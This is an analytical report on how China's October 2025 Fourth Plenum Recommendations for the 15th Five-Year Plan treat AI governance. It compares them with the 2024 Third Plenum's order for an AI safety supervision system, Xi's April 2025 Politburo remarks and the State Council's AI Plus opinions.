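# AI governance in the October 2025 Fourth Plenum recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan

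## How Party plenums and five-year plans set AI policy

China has drawn up five-year plans for its economy and society since 1953. The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of each plan, the government drafts the detail and the national legislature approves the result. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations (the Recommendations) for the fifteenth plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The committee mainly wanted artificial intelligence (AI) used across the whole economy. It gave AI governance one sentence and did not repeat its own order of July 2024 to build an "AI safety supervision system". Safety supervision may have lost priority, the leadership may have begun to count it as part of development policy, or the work may have moved into laws and standards. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what each kind of Chinese policy document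 is for.

A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, which acts on behalf of the Party's National Congress between the congresses held every five years and meets at least once a year, according to the Hangzhou government's explainer *What to know about key Party meeting* (2025). The committee has about 200 full members, many of them provincial leaders and ministers, so the people who vote for a plenum text often have to carry it out. The Politburo, which has some two dozen members, and its seven-man Standing Committee rank above the Central Committee. Xi Jinping leads both bodies, which revise the drafts before the plenum sees them.

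A five-year term normally has seven plenums. The third usually deals with economic and social policy, and for many years the fifth dealt with the coming five-year plan, as Harris (2026) explains in *Plenums and Plans in China*. This time the Third Plenum came late, in July 2024, and the Fourth Plenum, held from 20 to 23 October 2025, dealt with the plan. AI was a small item at a crowded and rather tense meeting. The communique, as reported in Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2025), also covers the appointment of a new vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission and the expulsion of fourteen people from the Party. Only 168 of the 205 full members attended, according to the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank.

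### The drafting of the Recommendations

Most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, the speech in which Xi (2025) presented the text. In January 2025 the Politburo decided that the Fourth Plenum would discuss the plan. Xi headed the drafting group, with Premier Li Qiang and three other senior leaders as deputies, and the group first met on 11 February. Later that month six teams visited 12 provincial-level regions, while Party and state departments researched 35 topics. Xi held a symposium with provincial leaders in Shanghai on 30 April, and Li Qiang held three more, including one for scientists and technologists. An online consultation drew over three million comments, which officials condensed into about 1,500 suggestions.

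On 4 August the leadership circulated a draft to selected Party members, including retired leaders, and sought views from the small non-Communist parties. The drafters made 218 changes in response to 452 opinions. The Central Committee adopted the text on 23 October, and the full version came out on 28 October. Harris suspects that the consultation, though large, was narrow, because the final text contains few if any radical proposals.

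The Recommendations are an intermediate stage in producing the five-year plan. FPRI (2026), an American think tank, estimates that preliminary research for the plan began in March 2024, before the Third Plenum met, and that officials started drafting the plan itself in March 2025. If that is right, they worked on the Recommendations and the plan at the same time for months. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, approved the finished plan (the Outline) on 12 March 2026. Xi's remarks on AI to the Politburo in April 2025 and the State Council's AI Plus policy in August both came during the drafting period, so the drafting group could draw on recent AI policy.

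### Who writes what, and with what force

Six kinds of document matter here.

| Document | Author | Force | Typical detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party resolution | Central Committee, at a plenum | Binds Party bodies and officials; not law | Reform tasks, sometimes with a deadline |
| Party recommendations | Central Committee, at a plenum | The basis on which the government drafts the plan | Mostly qualitative aims |
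| Plan outline | State Council drafts, NPC approves | Ministries and provinces must fit their policies to it | Targets, tasks and projects |
| State Council opinions | State Council (the cabinet) | Direct ministries and local governments; not law | Tasks for particular sectors |
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Legally binding on the state, companies and citizens | Duties, powers and penalties |
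| Standard | Standards authorities, with technical committees | Often voluntary, unless a regulator relies on it | Tests and thresholds |

The *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, joint Party and government rules in force since July 2012, list fifteen main kinds of official document. The Chinese text is available from the CECC, a US commission on China. A decision (决定) settles and arranges important matters, while opinions (意见) give views on an important problem and ways of handling it. The Third Plenum's text of 18 July 2024 is formally a decision, although it is usually called by its official English title, "Resolution". Recommendations (建议) are not among the fifteen kinds. Their force comes from the Party's authority over the government and, since March 2026, from statute.

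That statute is the National Development Planning Law, which the NPC passed on the same day as the Outline. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) describes the law as formalising the existing sequence: the Central Committee recommends, the State Council drafts and the NPC approves. Wei (2026), *Law on National Development Plans*, contains the text and its earlier drafts. Article 7 requires the State Council to draft the plan on the basis of the Party's recommendations. Articles 26 and 27 require ministries and regions to keep their policies in line with the plan's directions for industry and to give its major tasks priority for central funds. Under Article 34, superiors also consider progress on the plan when they assess a department's performance. An AI task therefore has some claim on funding and officials' attention if it reaches the Outline, but needs another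 route to them if it appears only in the Recommendations.

The Outline is also much more detailed. The English version, EUCLERA's *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has 18 parts and 62 chapters. Harris counts 20 quantified targets in it, eight of them binding, and 22 boxes of projects. The difference is deliberate, since Xi told the plenum that the aims in the Recommendations were "primarily qualitative" and that the drafters of the plan would settle the numbers and some of the specific arrangements. Almost any omission from the Recommendations could therefore be a detail left for the Outline. Checking whether the missing item appears there tests this explanation.

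Party resolutions, recommendations and State Council opinions are not part of China's legal hierarchy. The China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) lists four levels, from highest to lowest: the Constitution, laws, the State Council's administrative regulations, and departmental and local rules. The premier signs administrative regulations and department heads sign departmental rules, according to the Law Library of Congress (2014). The State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (2018), a notice meant to stop officials from issuing documents beyond their powers, bars government documents ranked below regulations and rules from creating licences, penalties or compulsory measures. In practice, officials treat notices, decisions and opinions much like law, according to course slides from the University of Würzburg.

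Politically, the order is reversed, and lawmakers adjust their drafts to plenum texts. The planning law is an example. In the April and September 2025 drafts, Article 1 referred to "giving play to" (发挥) the guiding role of national plans. The Fourth Plenum then used a stronger verb, "strengthen" (强化), and by December the drafters had switched to it. In the official explanation of the bill to the NPC, *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, Li (2026) cites the plenum's phrase as one of the reasons for the law.

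Standards are the most technical layer of AI policy. A 2025 standard on generative AI services was drafted under TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and is available in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Developers must reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard is formally a recommended one. But the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that before launching a model to the public, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and generative AI, and meet the CAC's standards. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable in such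 a competitive industry. Plenum texts are far less detailed than this standard, so the lack of a testing threshold in the Recommendations is not evidence about Chinese policy on testing.

### Safety, governance and supervision

Chinese has one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security. Xi used it in both senses in one sentence about the Recommendations, and the official translators wrote "national security" for 国家安全 and "public safety" for 公共安全. The choice is harder with AI. The generative AI standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET prefers "safety", reasoning that the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse.

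Neither "safety" nor "security" covers everything that Chinese regulators put under 安全. The China Media Project stresses that the standard's list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. It warns Western readers not to assume that a Chinese pledge on "AI safety" has the same content as one from an American laboratory. The warning is fair, but the term is broad and may also cover accidents or loss of control, so each use needs checking against its context.

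The term "governance" (治理, *zhili*) is also broad. Chinese officials write of macroeconomic, social and national governance, and in AI policy the term covers laws, technical standards, ethics codes and international diplomacy. An official told to improve AI governance could respond with any of these.

Supervision (监管, *jianguan*) is narrower than governance (治理) and means that an authority checks whether others follow the rules and acts when they do not. Article 4 of the planning law lists "market supervision" (市场监管) among the functions of government, alongside public services and environmental protection. English translations use "supervision", "regulation" or "oversight" for 监管, so the term is easy to lose track of. Because supervision is one part of governance, a text that uses 治理 where an earlier one used 监管 does not rule supervision out, but it leaves open whether any authority has to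 do the checking.

### Establish, improve, strengthen

Party drafters also choose their verbs with some care. By convention, they use 建立 ("establish") for something that does not yet exist, 完善 ("improve") for something that exists but needs work, and 加强 ("strengthen") for more effort on a task already under way. An order to establish a supervision system therefore implies that the leadership thought China lacked one, or at least a complete one, whereas an order to strengthen governance implies no new institution.

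The September 2025 draft of the planning law called for the state to "establish" (建立) a system of plans. By December the wording had changed to "establish and improve" (建立健全), presumably because China already had much of such a system.

Official English translations blur these differences. The Chinese text of Xi's speech, *关于《中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划的建议》的说明*, uses the verb 健全 for the national security system and 完善 for the social governance system. The English version translates both as "improving", and 加强 as "building up". CSET published its own translation of the Recommendations, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), because its translation manager thought Xinhua's version lost much of the nuance.

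It is possible to read too much into word choices. During the drafting of the planning law, 健全 also became 完善 in a phrase about macroeconomic governance, with no apparent change of policy. The difference between "establish" and the other verbs deserves weight, but differences among the words for "improve" probably deserve very little.

### What official wording can and cannot show

There is decent evidence that wording of this kind carries regular signals. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, collected 337,056 central laws, regulations and ministry rules from 1949 to 2023. They sorted passages by the message to lower officials, building on the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang's theory that Beijing mixes clear orders with deliberate vagueness. Passages may forbid or permit action, press officials for results, ask for flexible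 experiment, or leave the matter to unnamed "relevant departments". Three trained readers sorted the same passages independently. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, rose from 0.67 to 0.86 with practice, so reading the signals consistently takes training. The collection does not focus on plenum texts, which are more general than most ministry rules and probably harder to classify.

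Reading the text closely is most useful for identifying priorities and assignments, such as what the leadership included or left out, which heading it chose, and which body it told to act. It also shows what a ministry or provincial official would take from the text, which matters because lower levels of government work out the details themselves.

The plan cannot show how much money its tasks will receive. The planning law gives them priority in central spending but contains no sums. The plan also cannot show whether anyone enforces a rule; that evidence has to come from filings, penalties and inspections. Harris calls the plan "a partial guide", good for predicting some policies and not others. Omissions are especially hard to interpret. The Third Plenum set a 2029 deadline, within the new plan period, for more than 300 reform tasks, and a later text does not cancel one of those tasks by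 leaving it out.

The drafters' private intentions are harder to determine. Xi told the plenum how many changes the drafters made after August, but not what they were. Nobody outside the process can tell whether an early draft had a line on AI supervision, or who might have removed it.

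## The 2024 Third Plenum's order to build an AI safety supervision system

The order to build an AI safety supervision system, which the 2025 Recommendations leave out, is a single clause in the Third Plenum's Resolution, which runs to about 22,000 Chinese characters. The Resolution covers taxes, land, the army and much else, and mentions AI only four times. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise's selection of passages for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives all four mentions in Chinese and English and remarks that AI was not a central focus.

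The official English version is the CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024). The copy on the Beijing city government's website credits the translation to the Committee's Institute of Party History and Literature, so its wording has some official standing, but officials have to carry out the Chinese text.

| Item | Subject of the chapter | Chinese | Official English |
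|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Economic development | 完善推动……人工智能……等战略性产业发展政策和治理体系 | "improve the policy and governance systems for promoting the development of strategic industries" |
| 28 | Opening up to the world economy | 加强……人工智能……等领域的多边合作平台建设 | "redouble efforts to develop multilateral platforms for cooperation" in AI and other fields |
| 40 | Culture | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 | "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" |
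| 51 | National security | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |

Item 8 is industrial policy. AI comes second in a list of eight strategic industries, between next-generation information technology and aerospace, and the drafters wanted better policy and governance (治理) for all eight. Governance here is mostly meant to help these industries grow in an orderly way. The same sentence orders officials to establish (建立) a mechanism, but its purpose is to raise investment in the industries of the future. Item 8 also promises tighter constraints for environmental protection and safety, but does not mention AI in that context.

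The Belt and Road passage, item 28, is about diplomacy and contains nothing on risk. It names AI as one of seven fields in which China wants more multilateral cooperation, along with energy, taxation and disaster mitigation. Chinese officials were already working on such projects. The China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center opened on 19 July, the day after the Resolution was adopted, according to *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. In September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced a plan for AI cooperation with developing countries which, unlike item 28, endorsed shared frameworks for assessing AI risks.

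Item 40 concerns the internet. Its sentence on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, directly follows a call to manage news and propaganda work (新闻宣传) together with online public opinion. The official translators softened the Chinese term to "media communication". The sentence on generative AI uses the verb "improve" (完善), which is accurate because China had already issued interim measures on generative AI services in July 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counts 302 systems registered under those measures by the end of 2024, 238 of them in 2024. To register, a developer tests the model against a bank of questions and gives regulators access to it before launch. The provincial and national cyberspace authorities must then both approve it.

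Item 51 is the only item in which the drafters ordered officials to establish something specifically for AI. China already had a fairly demanding registration regime for chatbots, so the drafters probably wanted either something beyond it or a single system to replace scattered rules. Even so, the verb "establish" is some of the better textual evidence that the order was about more than the content of chatbots' answers.

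### AI among the public hazards

Item 51 has the official English heading "Improving the public security governance mechanisms", although "public safety" would describe most of its contents better. It starts with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards. Its last sentence calls for strengthening the cybersecurity system and establishing an AI safety supervision system (加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度).

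The drafters put the clause in a list of things that can hurt large numbers of ordinary people, which suggests they saw AI risk chiefly as a matter of public safety. If they had seen it chiefly as a matter of ideology, they could have put the clause in item 40. Item 53, on foreign sanctions and interference, would have suited a worry about hostile states, and the next chapter covers the armed forces. Concordia AI similarly concludes that the plenum classed AI safety as a matter of national security and public safety, alongside biological security and natural disasters.

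This classification could affect how officials design AI supervision, since item 51 sets out fairly specific tools for its other hazards: retroactive investigations into liability for workplace accidents, a responsibility system for food and drugs, and monitoring and early warning for biological risks. Officials could borrow from any of these, though the AI clause prescribes none of them.

The translators' choice of "safety" also supports this reading. The item uses 安全 repeatedly, and the English version translates it as "safety" or "security" depending on the subject, as in workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. For biological risks the translators wrote "biosafety and biosecurity", but for AI they wrote only "safety". Concordia AI points out that translations of some earlier documents had used "security" for AI. The translation is weak evidence of what some 200 committee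 members meant, but the institute that produced it works for the Central Committee and probably chose the word carefully.

The pairing with cybersecurity is the main reason for caution. China already had cybersecurity laws, a regulator in the CAC and a standards committee in TC260, so the clause could be an instruction to extend these to AI, mainly to protect models and data against attack. On balance, the Chinese looks more like two tasks than one, because the drafters used a different verb and noun for each half. The noun for cybersecurity, 体制, usually refers to how bodies are organised and divide their powers, while the noun for AI, 制度, usually refers to rules and procedures. The official English has "system" or "systems" for both.

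The order to supervise AI appears in the national security chapter, which opens with a call for officials to ensure that high-quality development and greater security "reinforce each other". Its place there therefore doesn't mean that safety outranked growth, and the idea that safety should serve development was already present in 2024.

### What the order left undecided

The clause does not name an agency. The CAC was the obvious candidate, but other ministries also had a stake in AI. Nor does 制度 ("system") imply a new body. The Resolution explicitly calls for new bodies elsewhere, as in item 39, which calls for coordination agencies to preserve China's cultural heritage.

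The clause doesn't list the risks it covers either. Fake news, leaks of personal data, help with making biological weapons and loss of human control over AI could all fall under 人工智能安全. These risks call for different kinds of supervision. A regulator can check for false or illegal content by sampling a chatbot's answers, but testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialist knowledge and probably access to the model before release.

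Perhaps the most telling gap is the lack of a legal instrument, because the drafters ordered a law to promote the private sector and an environmental code. The State Council's legislative plan of May 2024 had described an AI law as "under preparation", but the Resolution does not mention it. In July, the month of the plenum, an official of the national legislature signalled that lawmaking on AI would be gradual and would rely on existing rules where possible. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses the official's view alongside the plenum's order and says it is unclear how quickly a national law will progress. Two groups of experts had by then drafted AI laws, both with special requirements for systems above a certain size. The most likely explanation is that the leadership agreed that AI needed supervision before it agreed on how to supervise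 it.

The deadline for the AI safety supervision system is the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, on 1 October 2029. The same deadline applies to every reform task in the Resolution, from pensions to the management of state laboratories, so it does not indicate how urgent this one is. The Resolution sets no first step, interim date or test of completion for the system. A ministry could announce in 2029 that a set of voluntary standards was the system the Party had asked for, without contradicting the text.

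Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* and ChinaTalk both said in 2025 that the phrase was much less specific than what Xi had told the Politburo that April.

### How officials and scholars explained it

After a plenum, Party publishers release study guides to help officials understand and carry out the text. One is *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, published by Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press, which belong to the Party's Propaganda and Organization Departments. Some of its answers are much more detailed than the lines they explain. For example, it expands one short instruction on the supervision of social credit into four reasons and five groups of measures, including faster legislation. In its answer on "new productive forces", the Party's term for growth through advanced technology, it describes AI as a source of growth and praises how quickly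 China is applying it.

According to Concordia AI's summary, a Party study guide that accompanied the meeting told officials that development must not sacrifice safety, and urged forward-looking prevention and "constraint-based guidance". This is firmer than the Resolution. The guide acknowledged that safety and growth can conflict and indicated that safety should take priority, while the national security chapter assumes that they support each other. Forward-looking prevention also implies acting before harm occurs, rather than only punishing companies afterwards. However, study guides are teaching material and impose no duties on companies.

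In an interview with Xinhua on 12 August 2024 about the plenum and cyberspace governance, the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, spoke first of developing China's own large models and computing power, then of guiding their use in different sectors, and third of safety. He described safety as keeping to certain "bottom lines" through standards for testing and emergency response, and preventing fake information, intellectual property violations and leaks of personal information. The CAC already dealt with most of these everyday harms. The interview may reflect item 40, which covers cyberspace governance, more than item 51. But Zhuang led the agency most likely to do the supervising, and he gave no hint of a new institution.

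A month later, on 9 September, TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which divides risks into those inherent in the technology (models, data and systems) and those that arise in use. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) treats the framework as a first indication of what the plenum's supervision system might look like. The risks include hallucination (a model's presentation of false statements as fact), racial discrimination, threats to "ideological security", foreign states blocking the AI supply chain, and upheaval in traditional ideas about work and childbirth. The most extreme is that AI could acquire resources, reproduce itself and compete with humans for control. Concordia AI notes that the framework also covers misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but that few of its technical measures address these graver dangers.

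The framework is less closely tied to the Resolution than the timing suggests. TC260 presented it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's October 2023 proposals for international AI rules. The China Media Project traces the idea of a supervision system to the same initiative. If that is right, the Third Plenum took a foreign policy proposal and gave it the authority of a Central Committee decision at home. The framework is not binding, and the China Media Project calls it a roadmap or even a "wishlist".

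By January 2025, Chinese scholars had begun to suggest what the system should contain. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025), an article in Beijing Normal University's journal of social sciences, calls the system an inevitable choice in response to AI's risks. It also recommends the system as a way to remove institutional constraints and release new sources of economic growth. Zhang and Li, economists at the Institute of Industrial Economics of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, want government to lead, with help from markets and social groups. They argue that China must build an "AI safety governance system" (人工智能安全治理体系) to establish the supervision system. They do not speak for the leadership, but their article shows how easily the order could fit into development policy.

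### Safety concern or content control?

Among foreign analysts, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the order the most weight. In a thread that Bit Wise quotes, he called it the "clearest indication" so far that worries about AI safety had reached the top of the Party and that leaders meant to act on them. The China Media Project also judged that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda", but complained about the lack of specifics. Concordia AI described supervision as a new national priority and was sure that the government would carry out the order in some form.

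Statements by individual leaders support this view. In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI was a red line. A year later Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the same forum that AI needs safety measures as a car needs brakes, and called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a probable event with a large impact. Ding's remarks are more interesting because he had been a deputy head of the group that drafted the Resolution. Both men were addressing a foreign audience, which is a reason to discount their remarks somewhat.

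Others saw the Resolution as a continuation of existing policy. Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a note for the consultancy's clients, concluded that Beijing still saw AI governance through a "content-centric lens". Hutong argued, partly from history, that officials considered China's elaborate system for controlling the internet a success and turned to it again when generative AI arrived. The 2023 measures on generative AI borrowed from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Given the Party's long experience of policing public debate, officials also found it easier to picture the political damage from an unpredictable chatbot than more distant dangers.

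Interconnected's *WSJ Odd Lots Podcast Third Plenum on GenAI* (2024) came to a similar view. Generative AI appears only once in the Resolution, in the chapter on culture, and the newsletter took this as a sign that the leadership saw it as a threat to be managed rather than a great source of productivity. A language model's output depends on probabilities, so nobody can guarantee in advance what a chatbot will say, and a government that wants complete control of public discourse will dislike that. Interconnected still did not expect a crackdown like the one on private tutoring companies in 2021, and thought Beijing would "wait and see" whether the technology could help manufacturing and robotics.

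Both arguments are persuasive about item 40, but neither publication discusses the order in item 51. The Party's goals for chatbots in a chapter on culture do not establish its goals for AI supervision in a chapter on national security. The China Media Project does discuss the supervision system, but mistakenly presents it as a way of pursuing the goal in item 40. The two passages are eleven items and three chapters apart, and nothing in the text connects them.

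The sceptics have a better case when they argue from practice. At the end of 2024 the working part of Chinese AI supervision was the registration process, which tested mainly for forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The CAC ran this process, and its director had just described the plenum's meaning for AI in much the same terms. China had no national AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States. Shanghai and Beijing had each founded a local AI safety body, but Shanghai's dated from 8 July, before the plenum met, and by early 2025 Concordia AI had seen no news of the Shanghai body's activity.

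There were also a few signs of broader concerns. In January 2025 an annual Party conference on law enforcement and legislation noted the need for laws to fill gaps in fields including AI. The same month, TC260 published a draft list of standards it might develop, including ones on loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The list was a small step, but these two subjects have little to do with chatbots' political content. Concordia AI thought the main question for the year ahead was how government bodies would carry out the plenum's order, and whether this would lead to a national AI law or institutional changes.

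## Xi's April 2025 Politburo remarks and the August 2025 AI Plus policy

On 25 April 2025, nine months after the Third Plenum ordered an AI safety supervision system, the Politburo held a "collective study session" on strengthening the development and supervision (发展和监管) of AI, where Xi gave a speech. In August the State Council issued its AI Plus opinions, which direct ministries and provinces to spread AI through the economy. The Recommendations draw on both texts. They include the part about rules from Xi's sentence on managing AI risk, but leave out the part about monitoring and emergencies.

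### The study session and its lecturer

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes to Xinhua's report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). An outside expert usually lectures for most of the two hours, and Xi also speaks. According to ChinaTalk, Party staff prepare the lecture with the expert to suit the leader's priorities, sometimes for months and with as many as three rehearsals. The sessions therefore tend to settle and publicise views the leader already holds. Ministries sometimes repeat the wording. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 session.

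Xinhua published only a summary of Xi's speech. Its report is about 1,000 Chinese characters long, with no tasks for ministries and no deadlines. The speech matters because Xi gave it and was also in charge of drafting the Recommendations.

The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its former president. In 1986 he co-founded China's first AI research institute, according to *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs. Analysts drew different conclusions from the choice. In Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of comments from Stanford University's DigiChina project, Helen Toner of CSET noted that Zheng does not work in the areas of AI that are now booming, and took this as a further sign that the Politburo had no special interest in them. ChinaTalk pointed out that he has called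 AI a double-edged sword. The only other expert to brief the Politburo on AI, Gao Wen in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Neither Zheng's lecture nor the policy suggestions he gave the Politburo are public, so his selection is weak evidence of what the leaders heard about risk.

### Self-reliance and applications

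Most of Xi's speech was about catching up and putting AI to use. He said China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and called for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. He wanted an AI hardware and software system that is 自主可控, "autonomous and controllable", which DigiChina's editors explain as free of problematic dependence on foreign countries. In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society treats this as a direct response to the threat of falling behind and to American technology controls.

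Xinhua put "application-oriented" in its headline, next to self-reliance. ChinaTalk found that similar phrases were much less prominent in the 2018 report. Xi said China's advantages were abundant data, a complete industrial system, many possible uses for AI and a huge market. He wanted companies to lead innovation, with universities, research institutes and users taking part, and promised support through tax policy, government procurement and AI education at every level. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concludes that Beijing thinks it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, without a race to AGI.

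Xi ended the speech by saying that AI could be an "international public good" and offering to help developing countries build up their technology. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a link to international statements on AI safety that had used similar language. ChinaTalk argues more convincingly that Xi meant sharing the benefits of AI, whereas the scientists behind those statements meant preventing its harms.

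### Xi's words on risk

The passage on risk is two sentences long, about a tenth of the report. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), from the American think tank CSIS, has the Chinese beside an English translation. In the first sentence Xi said that AI brings great opportunities and also great risks. In the second he told officials to speed up writing and improving laws and regulations, policies and systems, norms for applications, and ethical guidelines. He also told them to build a system of technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response (构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). The aim was "safe, reliable and controllable" AI (安全、可靠、可控). Here "controllable" presumably refers to the technology itself, while in the passage on chips it refers to dependence on foreigners.

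Singer called the speech Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI were more measured. They noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that such documents usually give safety a sentence or two, not a paragraph. The exact phrase about monitoring and emergency response was also new, but similar mechanisms had already appeared in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" went back at least to the 2018 session. Toner was struck mainly by how little had changed. The report does not mention language models, generative AI, AI agents or AGI.

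Wagner and Zhou's judgment that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy seems about right. Xi named no particular risk, so he could have meant anything from false information to loss of control. He described the opportunities as 前所未有 ("never existed before") and the risks as 前所未遇 ("never encountered before"). Xinhua's English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), translates these as "unprecedented" and "not seen before". The difference in meaning is small, and the second phrase may simply avoid repetition.

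The session's title puts "supervision" (监管) on a level with development, but Xi's reported speech contains the word only once, outside the paragraph on risk, in a call to improve (完善) the institutions and mechanisms of AI supervision (监管体制机制). The Third Plenum had used "establish" (建立) and had specified *safety* supervision, so the leadership had already stopped repeating the order in its original form six months before the Fourth Plenum. Xi may have been thinking of the CAC's existing registration process for chatbots, but ChinaTalk judged that the Third Plenum's order had yet to produce anything substantive, apart from a new association that seemed mainly a forum for talking to foreigners. The new system Xi called for in the speech was the one for monitoring and emergencies.

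### The AI Plus opinions

The government was promoting AI Plus before the Politburo met. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* (2025) notes that the 2025 Government Work Report, the premier's annual report to the legislature, reaffirmed the initiative. The detailed policy came on 26 August, when the State Council (2025) published opinions dated 21 August. Of their 14 numbered items, the first six each deal with a field in which officials should promote AI:

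- science and technology, including AI-driven research and large models for scientists
- industry, including manufacturing, farming and services
- consumption, from connected cars to companion apps
- public wellbeing, mainly work, education, health and care
- governance capacity, such as city management, public safety and environmental monitoring
- global cooperation, including help for developing countries and support for the United Nations' role in AI governance

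"Governance capacity" (治理能力) means using AI to govern. The governance of AI itself comes up under global cooperation, where it is treated as diplomacy, and in the last item, which covers safety. The other items in the second half cover models, data, computing power, conditions for applications, open-source software, skilled workers, and finance and law.

The State Council names only one department, the NDRC, the state planning agency, which has to coordinate the work. The NDRC's high-tech department published an essay on the policy the same day. In a passage quoted in Backer's (2025) *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题*, the department presents AI Plus as the successor to an earlier programme, "Internet Plus", and as a way to seize the commanding heights of global competition in AI. This passage fits well with Backer's argument that official Chinese thinking treats risk as secondary to development.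 Another official explanation, summarised by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, fits less well. Security and trust are among its five principles, and it favours stricter rules for high-risk uses such as finance and self-driving cars.

### What the 70 and 90 percent targets measure

The State Council wants the adoption rate (普及率) of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. An agent is software that carries out tasks for its user. The goal for 2035 is an "intelligent economy and smart society", with no figure attached. CSET's English version translates 普及率 as "penetration rate" in the 2027 target and "adoption rate" in the 2030 target.

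The State Council did not say whether the percentages refer to people, households, companies or devices sold, each of which would produce a different number, and it gave no starting figure. Nothing in the text requires 90 percent of the economy to run on AI. The opinions give examples of smart devices, including connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables, and China Electronics News (2025), a trade paper, has a similar but shorter list. If a phone with a built-in AI assistant counts, the targets may be fairly easy to reach.

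Local officials adopted the figures without clearing this up. In its AI Plus action plan of December 2025, Chongqing promised over 70 percent by 2026 and over 80 percent by 2027, ahead of the national schedule. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan for the new five-year period, gives the 2030 target as 90 percent in a table of 13 indicators, with a dash for the 2025 level. The city also promises to set up monitoring of key AI indicators in line with national arrangements, so it may not yet have had a way to measure this one.

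The Chongqing table classes the adoption rate as "expected" (预期性), meaning that it is not binding. Only two indicators are binding, and both concern content safety. They use the same thresholds for illegal training data and acceptable output as the 2025 standard on generative AI. These classifications reflect the approach of officials in only one city.

### The opinions' clauses on safety, law and ethics

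Item 13 is mostly about money, including state investment, public funding and government procurement, but its last two sentences are about rules. Officials are to improve AI laws, regulations and ethical guidelines, and to advance legislative work "related to the healthy development of AI". This does not require a separate AI law, since amending existing laws would also satisfy it. Officials should also "optimise" (优化) the systems for security assessment and filing (备案), the registration of AI services. "Optimise" could mean making registration either stricter or simpler.

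Only item 14, the last, is wholly about safety. It covers the security of models, data, infrastructure and applications. Unlike Xi's speech, it names some risks: opaque "black-box" models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination, all familiar faults of systems already in use. It omits loss of control and help with biological weapons, both of which TC260 included in its 2024 framework.

Item 14 also repeats Xi's phrase about monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost exactly, but replaces the verb "build" (构建) with "establish and improve" (建立健全). Including the phrase in a State Council policy gave the idea more authority than a report of a speech could. But the State Council did not name a body to run the system or give a date for it.

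The rest of the item is mild in tone. It relies on government guidance and industry self-discipline, and calls for an "inclusive and prudent" approach with different categories and grades of management. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* (2025) describes this approach as flexible and tiered. The word 监管 ("supervision") occurs four times in the Chinese text, but never refers to supervising AI itself. Three uses are about using AI to supervise something else, such as workplace safety or public tenders, and the fourth is about the risks of investing state capital in AI.

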